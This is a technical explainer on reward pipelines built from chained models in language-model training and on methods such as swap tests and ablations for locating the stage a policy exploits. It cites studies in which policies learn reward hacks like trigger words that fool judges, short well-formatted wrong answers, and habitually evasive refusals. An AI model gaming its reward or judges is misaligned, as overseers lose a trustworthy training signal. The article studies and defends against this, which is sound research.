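# Finding which stage a policy exploits when its reward comes from a chain of learned models

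## What a reward pipeline is and what it means to find the exploited stage

In the reinforcement learning part of a language model's training, the developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, has it write several answers to a prompt, gives each answer a numerical score, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score its reward. The reward is the only feedback the policy gets, so if a bad answer scores high, training makes similar answers more common.

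The source of the reward has changed over the years. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs the labelers would prefer. Finally, they optimize the first model against the reward model's scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by checking the final answer or running tests. No such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

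So developers replaced the labelers with models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model either labels the preference data for a reward model or scores the policy's outputs directly, two uses that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model chose between pairs of answers according to written principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is the bigger problem for reward hacking, because noise tends to average out over a long training run while a consistent bias keeps rewarding the same errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an RLAIF reward inherits the blind spots of the model that supplies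 it.

A reward pipeline is the whole chain of models and tools that turns a policy's output into a reward, and each model, tool or combining rule in it is a stage. Rewards used to come from one scoring model and now come from several. An overall mark from a single model is hard to audit, so developers break it into criteria, which another model writes for each prompt. The scoring model may lack the facts it needs, so a search tool fetches evidence. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the core of such a system as a generator of criteria, an evaluator that scores each criterion and a rule that builds the final feedback from the scores.

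### One answer on its way through a pipeline

The following chain is an invented example, though each stage has a close published counterpart. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric writer, which is a model that generates grading criteria for a prompt, produces this rubric:

- States that ibuprofen together with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5)
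- Names an alternative painkiller and advises asking a doctor or pharmacist (weight 3)
- Is clearly organized (weight 1)
- Recommends a specific dose of ibuprofen (weight −1)

Real rubrics are much like this but longer. Lambert reprints a rubric-writing prompt that specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 and small negative weights for common mistakes.

The policy, which does not see the rubric, writes three neat bullet points. It warns about bleeding and tells the user to ask a pharmacist, but it names no alternative painkiller.

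A filter first drops outputs that are empty, truncated, or impossible for later stages to parse. The developer has to decide what reward a failure receives. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a response without a valid judgment receives no reward during policy training. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for training models on creative writing, a failed scoring call receives a fallback reward of 0.4. Under that rule, a policy whose stories usually score 0.3 would get a higher reward by writing text that makes the scoring call fail.

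Next, a rewriter normalizes the text so that formatting does not affect the later stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a simpler version of this stage, an extractor that pulls a value out of the response before anything checks it. A language model at this stage can also improve the content. If it turns a vague "be careful, your blood is thin" into a clear statement about bleeding risk, the policy gets credit for a statement it didn't write.

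The next stage is the verifier. A judge is any language model that scores or compares outputs, and a verifier is a judge that decides whether one criterion, claim or proof holds. Some judges have information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, the judge receives a reference passage that the policy never gets. In the warfarin example, the verifier correctly accepts the bleeding criterion. It also accepts the second criterion, which is a false positive because the answer meets only half of it. It finds the answer clearly organized and finds no recommended dose.

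Last, a rule combines the verdicts. The rule in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the sum of all absolute weights. Here the result is (5 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 1.0. With a correct verdict on the second criterion, it would be 0.7.

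The formula that combines the scores counts as a stage because it can be at fault even when every score that enters it is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for correctness, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had moved to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two points out of three under the equal weights. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of training that any rule that treats two such rewards alike drives the policy toward the one that is easier to obtain, wherever the policy starts. In their illustration, a small model trained on correctness plus brevity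 was asked for the remainder of 46^925 divided by 21 and answered only "1", when the correct answer is 4.

### How the reward changes the policy

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the most common training algorithm in Shan and Shao's table of rubric methods. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the pipeline scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that is equally generous to every answer to a prompt does no harm, but a flaw that only some answers trigger does. Suppose three answers to the warfarin question mention neither a pharmacist nor an alternative and score 0.7, while a fourth scores 1.0 because the judge gives it credit for a half-met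 criterion. The average is 0.775, so training reinforces only the fourth answer.

Repeated over thousands of prompts, this can become reward hacking, in which the policy raises the training reward without improving what the designers wanted the reward to measure, or while making it worse. Li and colleagues restate a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a training reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if there are two policies such that one has a higher average training reward and the other has a higher average true reward.

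Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a model that hacks its reward may score well on both, because it has become better at raising a score that doesn't quite measure the right thing. Testing on new prompts therefore cannot reveal the problem if the same pipeline grades the answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls the training rubric's own score "guaranteed to rise", and so uninformative by itself.

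Nobody can observe the true reward, so researchers use a second judge to check the results of training. The training judge produces the scores that train the policy. The reference judge, often called the gold judge, is a stronger judge or a panel of them that researchers keep out of training. They don't train on the reference judge mainly because it costs too much. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its reference judge at 20 times that of its training judge, which makes it affordable for periodic checks but not for every output at every step.

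A reference judge can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues use three leading models from different families and still describe the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Yang and colleagues check whether their two judges' scores move apart during training, rather than interpreting the size of the gap, since one judge may be stricter. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, but it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that this argument does not cover a reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes, so they also look at which criteria the training judge wrongly credits.

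### Stages inside and outside the training loop

In the warfarin example, the filter, the rewriter, the verifier and the combining rule are inside the training loop because they process fresh outputs while the policy trains. A rubric writer that finished its lists before training began is outside the loop, and so is a model that labeled preference data for a reward model. Neither processes this policy's outputs during the run, so the policy can exploit them only through what they left behind, which is a fixed list of criteria for the rubric writer and the reward model's learned preferences for the labeler.

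A policy might learn to write text that misleads a verifier into giving a high score, but it cannot influence a rubric that was written before training. It can still exploit a fixed rubric. Yang and colleagues point out that a criterion rewarded identically at every step is a stable target, and that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn credit for organization wherever that criterion appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

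It also changes how researchers find the exploited stage. They can test a verifier by running a better one over stored outputs, but to test a labeler they have to relabel the data, train a new reward model on the new labels and then score the outputs again. The reward model may have added faults of its own, so a bad score from it does not by itself show that the labels were bad.

Whether a stage is part of the training loop depends on the setup. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write long research reports using rubrics that evolve during training, so the rubric writer is part of the loop. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and policy together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

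### What makes a stage the exploited one

For teams of AI agents, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake in a failed run a "decisive error" if the run would succeed once that action was corrected and the later steps followed from the correction. Similarly, the exploited stage of a reward pipeline is the one whose replacement by a sound stage would remove the unearned part of the reward. In the warfarin example, a verifier that reads the whole criterion removes the unearned 0.3, but a better filter does not. A single lucky answer is not reward hacking, so the claim has to hold on average over many outputs from a policy that training has pushed toward the unearned reward.

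A problem that appears at one stage may have been caused by an earlier one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about agents. In a reward pipeline, suppose the rewriter had added an alternative painkiller to the text. The verifier would have been right to accept the criterion, but anyone comparing its verdict with the policy's original answer would blame the verifier.

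More than one stage can also pass the test. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing the earliest decisive error, which is reasonable for a run that unfolds step by step but less helpful here. The second warfarin criterion joins two requirements with "and". The verifier made the error, because the wording was clear and the verifier applied only half of it. But if the rubric writer had split the criterion in two, even the current verifier would probably have rejected the missing half. That repair might take one more line in the rubric writer's prompt, whereas a stronger verifier would use more compute on every output for the rest of training. In this case the stage that made the error is not the easiest one to fix, so anyone who names "the" exploited stage should say which of the two they mean.

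Engineers faced this problem before anyone trained language models on rubrics. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) treats "how does the system fail?" and "how to improve the system?" as separate questions. It studies an image-captioning system in which one model detected objects, another composed sentences from the detected words and a third picked the best sentence. One caption described a blender on top of a cake, though the image contained no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. To find the best repair, Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output, then reran the system. Correcting the detector improved results by 18%, correcting the language model by 3% and correcting the ranker by 27%, although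 the system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

In the same study, correctly repairing one component sometimes made the caption worse, because later components had adapted to the flaws of earlier ones. A better stage therefore may not produce a better reward, so researchers have to run the whole pipeline with the replacement and measure the result.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, attribute the difficulty of blaming one component to missing specifications. In a tax program, each component's output is right or wrong for the input it received, so blame is easy to assign, but nobody can write a rule like that for a good caption. Reward pipelines fall in between. The verifier's question, "Does this text meet this criterion?", is close to a specification, while the rubric writer's instruction, "list what matters in a good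 answer", is not. It will therefore usually be easier to show that a verifier is at fault than that a rubric writer is.

Researchers can test the counterfactual in a few ways. A swap test rescores the same outputs with one stage replaced, to see how much of the reward gain disappears. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison is a swap test. Their training judge and reference panel share the prompts, the rubrics and the combining rule, so a gap between the two rewards comes from the verdicts. An ablation trains the policy again with one stage removed or changed, which requires a new run, and the policy may find a different flaw. In a planted-flaw experiment, researchers add the flaw themselves, so they know the exploited stage in advance and can check whether a detection method finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this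 with a second judge that adds a bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise.

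## How errors combine when models are chained

The captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied shows how errors combine when no policy is searching for them. Its language model, which had no access to the image, turned the detector's words into 500 candidate sentences, and a reranker chose among them. Crowdworkers judged 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 images satisfactory, and the percentage gains given earlier for each repair are relative to that baseline. Correcting only the detector's output raised the share to 68.0%, correcting only the language model's output raised it to 59.3%, and correcting only the ranking raised it to 73.6%. Making all three repairs raised it to 86.9%.

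The designers had suspected the detector most, and more than half of the objects it listed were wrong. But the language model still had to turn any corrected word list into captions. When workers corrected only the words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%, because the language model could not always build a sensible sentence around the right verb. For example, it wrote "A woman holding an office". A better ranking goes straight to the user, and it can make up for earlier mistakes as long as the reranker's ten best captions include a good one. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten.

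Nushi and colleagues use the term "non-monotonic error" for repairs that make the final output worse. In their example, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the system described the bear as sitting on a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the system described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, though there was no person in the picture. Kästner and colleagues suggest that this happened because the repair also raised the detector's confidence in "glasses" from 0.63 to 1, and the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, added a person to wear them.

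The blender on the cake illustrates entanglement, in which an error can't be attributed to a single component. The detector gave "blender" a score of only 0.57, the language model ranked the sentence 108th of its 500, and any of the three components could have kept the blender out of the caption. Over the whole set of images, though, the gains from repairing the components separately sum to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by repairing them together. So entanglement that is obvious in single captions had little effect on the average gain.

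Chains of language models have the same problem. In *PARM*, Fan, Shao and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn a word problem into a mathematical formulation and another to write code that solves it, with a reward model choosing among candidates at each step. A correct but overcomplicated formulation can score well at the first step and then lead to code that fails. To address this, they train the reward models on whether the final program worked. A rewriter in a reward pipeline carries a similar risk because it may produce text that looks better on its own but that the verifier handles badly.

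### Gates, sums and products

Many reward pipelines also contain several stages that check the same output. How their errors combine depends on the rule used to combine their results. In an invented example, one checker accepts 20% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones, and a second accepts 10% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones.

| Rule | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Difference |
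|---|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Second checker alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.02 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| Either suffices, independent errors | 0.28 | 0.995 | 0.715 |
| Both must accept, fully overlapping errors | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Either suffices, fully overlapping errors | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

If two checkers have false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.1 and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept an output lowers the rate to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the first checker also accepts every bad output that the second accepts, the combined rate is 0.1, no better than the second checker alone. Real judges' errors overlap enough to bring them closer to the second case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide about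 as much information as two independent votes.

The rule for combining the checkers' verdicts also affects what a swap test can find. If both checkers must accept, an exploit has to fool both, so replacing either one with a sound checker removes the reward, and both stages count as exploited. If one acceptance is enough, an exploit that fools both checkers still earns reward after either one is replaced, so a researcher who swaps one stage at a time would find no exploited stage. Swapping stages in combination avoids this problem. The effect can then be divided among the stages, for instance with Shapley attribution, which averages each stage's effect over every order of replacement.

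The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes a gate of the first kind. When the model was trained to follow instructions such as a required length or format, a response had to pass a Python check of the constraint, and a judge had to find that it addressed the user's request. With the Python check alone, the model circumvented the request.

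For longer lists of requirements, averaging about 22 criteria per prompt, Reflection rewarded a response only if it passed every criterion. If a judge recognizes each met criterion 95% of the time, independently, and wrongly accepts an unmet one 20% of the time, even a perfect response passes all 22 only 32% of the time. A response that misses one criterion passes 7% of the time. Averaging the verdicts would give the two responses average scores of 0.95 and 0.92, which is a weak incentive to meet the last criterion. Reflection found that the all-or-nothing rule produced more fully correct responses than averaging did.

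Scores on a continuous scale can be averaged or multiplied. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.6 at each of two stages, and a lopsided one scores 1.0 and 0.3. Averaging favors the lopsided answer, 0.65 to 0.60, while multiplying favors the balanced one, 0.36 to 0.30. If a flaw inflates one of the two scores by 0.3, averaging adds 0.15 to the reward of any answer, however bad. Under multiplication, the flaw adds the most to answers that are otherwise good. It adds 0.27 if the other score is 0.9, but only 0.03 if the other score is 0.1.

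Multiplying scores has the drawback that one wrongly low score can wipe out the whole reward. Reflection multiplied a preference reward by penalties after its model started habitually asking needless follow-up questions. To limit the damage from false alarms, it weighted each penalty based on how often human labelers agreed with the grader's flag.

### Random errors and the difference that decides learning

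The last column of the table is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's index or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, show why it matters in training with GRPO. A good answer earns a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and a bad answer does so with a probability equal to the false positive rate. The average gap between them is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ in the group, so the gap in the training signal is J/σ. In the simplest version, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the probability p of a bad answer follows

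dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes progress slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. The model initially solved about 12.8% of validation problems. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1 it solved 0.16%, which fits the theory's prediction that the boundary between improvement and decline is at J = 0.

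The evidence is weaker for their further conclusion that noise affects only the speed of learning and not the final result. The experiments ended before the noisy runs had caught up. Many training setups also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. With that penalty, their equations have an equilibrium at which some bad answers remain, and its position depends on J.

The kind of error mattered too. At J = 0.3, a checker that rejected 70% of good programs and accepted no bad ones led to 16.0%, and one that accepted 70% of bad programs and rejected no good ones led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this difference with their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster convergence for the second checker. The equation above fits better. On a problem the model gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.19 under the first checker and 0.44 under the second,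 so learning is initially more than twice as fast under the first.

This theory counts every pipeline in the table and most real verifiers as safe, but a policy can still learn to exploit a judge. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a language model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a mathematics benchmark. That gives J = 0.50, so by Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb training would take about twice as long. The same survey also describes a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them as a correct answer.

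### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that a verdict depends only on chance and whether the answer is right. However, a judge model makes the same mistake on similar outputs, and a policy can learn to produce more of those outputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and list a theory of such exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

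*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and consistent errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. Random errors, and consistent rejections of a certain format, only delayed learning. Consistent false positives were worse. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and kept mostly correct reasoning, but accuracy stalled below the level reached without checker errors. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

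Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger's conditional advantage, which is how well outputs containing the trigger do under the true checker compared with the other outputs in their group. Rewarding a trigger that tends to appear in bad outputs teaches the policy to produce them. If the trigger tends to appear in good outputs, every output soon gets full reward, so the training signal is lost.

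Another experiment in the same paper shows that a checker with a lower average error rate can lead to worse results. One checker accepted wrong answers within a tolerance on either side of the correct value, while the other accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker had strictly fewer false positives at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model toward consistent over- or underestimates.

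Not every consistent error gets exploited. The main counterexample is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of test suites that let some wrong programs through. It found no amplification of these false positives during training, although close to half of the leaked reward still went to real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. A bug that passes the tests for one task often doesn't help on the next, so the policy may have had nothing general to learn from these bugs.

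A short calculation shows how a tiny error rate can become a large one. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from where it started. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimization pressure. If p is an output's starting probability, q its probability after training and r its reward, the objective is the sum of q·r − β·q·ln(q/p) over all outputs. Setting its derivative to the same constant for every output, because the probabilities must sum to 1, gives the optimum:

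q is proportional to p · exp(r/β)

Rad and colleagues use the same form for a single training step. In a hypothetical example, an exploit accounts for 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs and gets a reward of 1, while everything else gets 0.3. At β = 0.1, the exploit's weight relative to the rest is (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1.1, so it accounts for 52% of the optimal policy's outputs. Its share would be 3% at β = 0.2 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.05.

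A sample of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would contain one case of this exploit on average, and no cases 37% of the time. A low error rate on those outputs therefore does not bound the error after training. The formula also implies that an exploit needs a surplus reward of about β × ln(1/p) to make up half of all outputs. An exploit that is ten times rarer under the starting policy needs only 2.3β more, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1.

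### Which flaw wins, and when

Reward pipelines have more than one flaw. Suppose, again with invented figures, that flaw A is in the verifier and flaw B in the rewriter. A affects 1% of the starting outputs and adds 0.2 to their reward. B affects only 0.01% but adds 0.7. The formula gives these shares at the optimum:

| | Outputs exploiting A | Outputs exploiting B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.01% |
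| β = 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.4% | 98.7% |

The common flaw with the smaller surplus leads under light pressure, and the rare flaw with the larger surplus leads under heavy pressure. Their shares are equal when β is the difference in surplus divided by the logarithm of the ratio of starting shares, which is 0.5 / ln(100), or about 0.11. A researcher who tracked only A would see it spread and then nearly vanish as pressure increased, and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

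So the exploited stage can change without any change to the pipeline. Which stage counts as the most exploited also depends on what the researcher measures. A swap test measures lost reward, and each output that exploits B receives 3.5 times as much unearned reward as one that exploits A. By that measure, B overtakes A earlier, at β of about 0.15.

For a related reason, repairing one stage can lead the policy to exploit another. At β = 0.05, a swap test on stored outputs would correctly attribute almost all of the unearned reward to the rewriter, so the verifier would look harmless. But if the developer repairs the rewriter and trains again at the same β, flaw A in the verifier no longer competes with flaw B, and flaw A's share at the optimum is 36%.

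A run may stop far from the optimum, so the flaw it reaches first may differ from the one that dominates at the optimum. Reflection models a behavior's spread using an equation from population genetics, in which the behavior's log-odds grow in proportion to g · π(1 − π), where π is its current share and g is its reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. For a rare behavior, the speed depends on share times advantage, and by that measure A starts about 29 times as fast as B. Rarity has little effect on the optimum but greatly slows progress toward it, so a run of ordinary length may show A even if B dominates at the optimum. Sampling adds to the delay, because at 256 outputs per step, the number Egashira and colleagues used, B appears about once in 39 steps at first. Experiments with planted flaws have measured such onset times directly.

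Reflection fitted the equation's one free constant on a single run and took the other inputs from a few dozen scored groups at the start of training. The same approach, applied to the reward itself, predicted the gain in each reward component across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best reward among several samples from the starting policy, had a correlation of 0.46. Reflection also used the equation to forecast which bad habits a given reward would amplify, and changed rewards and filters to suppress rigid templates and unnecessary formatting. This is good evidence that starting share and reward advantage contain most of the information needed for these predictions, though it comes from one developer's training recipe.

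*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) uses the same two factors to predict which exploit of a judge will become dominant. Its exposure score combines how often the starting policy produces a type of empty answer, such as a stock opening phrase, with how often the judge accepts it as correct on 471 mathematics problems. The audit tests the exact string that the policy produces most often, because the acceptance rate for one string can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its type. An audit that averages over variants can therefore miss an exploit even if it tests the right type.

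A behavior can become more common during training without a flaw in any stage. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) starts from the Price equation, a result in evolutionary biology. For any trait measurable from an output, a training step changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step changed each output's probability. A trait that tends to occur in well-rewarded outputs will therefore spread, even if no stage rewards the trait itself.

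The equation closely tracked how a small model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. The model answered arithmetic questions with a user's suggestion attached and was rewarded only for correctness. So a rise in self-praise or bullet points does not show that the judge rewards either. Testing that requires adding or removing the feature in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again.

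An exploit can also become more common by hitchhiking, which means occurring alongside behavior that is already rewarded. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, while rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers faded before they could do harm. The starting share in the formula is therefore only a first estimate, because ordinary learning can raise or lower it before the exploit itself is rewarded. However, in both Rad and colleagues' equations and Soubki and colleagues' simulation, a behavior that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

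### Rewards without an upper limit

The examples so far kept rewards between 0 and 1, but a reward model's raw score is unbounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can then fail in a different way. They write the reward as true quality plus an error and examine how often the error is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

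When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, without performing any better. For example, raising one output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds less than 0.1 to the KL divergence. If the judge mistakenly gives that output a reward of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. The other 99% of outputs can stay as they were, so monitoring the KL divergence would not reveal the problem.

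If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent of quality in practice. They also point out that the bad policies in their proof are only some of the high-scoring policies, so training may not find them.

The two open reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. One test searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have gained a few hundredths of a point while adding more than 13 units of KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test a replacement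 for the KL penalty, it had to add heavy tails artificially. For systems that sample several answers and pick one by its score, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) recommends adapting to each prompt and distrusting the highest scores where the tail is heavy.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not the exploit that reached 52% with a reward of 1. Where the developer puts the cap matters, because a sum is heavy-tailed if one term is heavy-tailed and the others are light-tailed and independent of it. Multiplication can produce a heavy tail even when none of the scores has one. For example, the product of two independent, exponentially distributed scores is heavy-tailed. Inspecting each reward model separately would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the rule that combines the scores.

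## AI labels distilled into a judge

In the basic form of RLAIF, a labeler picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict the labeler's choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The labeler's errors therefore reach the policy only if the reward model learns them.

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that the first answer is better. If the labeler gives one answer a 90% chance of being better, the reward model learns to score it about ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, above the other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The reward model can copy the labeler's flaws or introduce new ones by imitating it poorly. A developer who finds the policy exploiting the reward model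 needs to know which has happened, because training a better reward model on the same labels helps only if the labels were right.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would help a user get into a neighbor's wifi, for example.

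A rewriting stage came before any reward. The model answered a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, criticized its answer according to a written principle, and then revised the answer. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each revision, and produced four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

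This rewriter determines what the policy tends to write when reinforcement learning begins. In the formula from the previous section, it sets the starting probability p of each output but does not change the reward r. Unlike the rewriter in the warfarin example, it does not edit outputs before a judge sees them, so it cannot cause the policy to be rewarded for text the policy didn't write.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique barely changed the revisions' harmlessness scores, so errors in the critiques mostly did not make later stages worse.

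A rewriter's errors can matter more in pipelines without a labeler. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used critique and revision to teach a chatbot to avoid a topic named in its instructions. They dropped the labeler and treated each revision as preferred to its original in training. But the rewriter tended to leave the forbidden topic in when its input included the plan another step had used to write the conversation. They removed the plan from the input and filtered out revisions that still mentioned the topic.

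In the reinforcement learning phase of Constitutional AI, the labeler received a conversation, two possible answers and one of 16 principles, and had to choose between the answers. The probabilities it gave to the two answers became the label. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Policies that trained for too long on this reward became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions. They also added boilerplate to most such answers, for example telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues describe three changes that seemed to help, all of them made before the policy's own training:

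- They rewrote some of the labeler's principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, which addresses the harshness directly.
- They had the labeler use many principles instead of one, which made the reward model's scores more robust.
- They made the labels less confident before the reward model learned from them.

The last change mattered most when the labeler reasoned in writing before choosing. Its reasoning usually settled on one option, so the labels were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to 40–60% worked better than restricting them to 20–80%.

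The likely reason is that the restriction shrinks reward gaps. A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a score gap of ln(99), or 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. For a single pair of answers, this elevenfold reduction has the same effect on the optimal policy as making the KL penalty 11 times stronger. The restriction therefore makes the policy pursue the labeler's choices less strongly, without correcting any of them.

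All this is weak evidence about which stage the policy exploited. Bai and colleagues call the improvements qualitative, and none of the changes targets the boilerplate specifically. They also didn't report how the labeler would have scored the boilerplate answers, which would have shown whether the labeler's own labels were bad or the judge imitated them badly.

The same paper has a clearer case involving human labelers. Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who supplied its labels had rewarded evasive answers. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old human labels fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect the model was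 becoming more and more evasive. Evaluators with the old instructions would probably have favored evasive answers, as the labelers did, and the decline would not have shown up.

### Reward models that go stale

A reward model usually learns from outputs of the starting policy. As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. A developer can periodically label new outputs and retrain the reward model, but that is slow.

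Their alternative skips the reward model. During training, the labeler rates each output from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives to each. They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts with the same small labeler, PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators preferred the summaries from the method without a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length.

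This ablation removes the reward model, but it also changes the labeler's task. With a reward model, the labeler compares two summaries, and without one it rates each summary alone. PaLM 2 XS was bad at comparisons. It chose the same position, usually the second, in 56% of cases even after Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, while the largest PaLM 2 model did so in 18%. Lee and colleagues averaged the labels from both orders, which removes the bias but leaves little information when the model's choice depends on the order. Some of the direct method's advantage may therefore come from giving the labeler an easier task, and the experiment cannot show how much comes from avoiding staleness.

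Distillation can also remove errors. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, while the reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%. The two figures come from different test sets, but the labeler's set was probably easier because it contained only pairs that humans had judged confidently. The reward model probably did better because a labeler's random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset.

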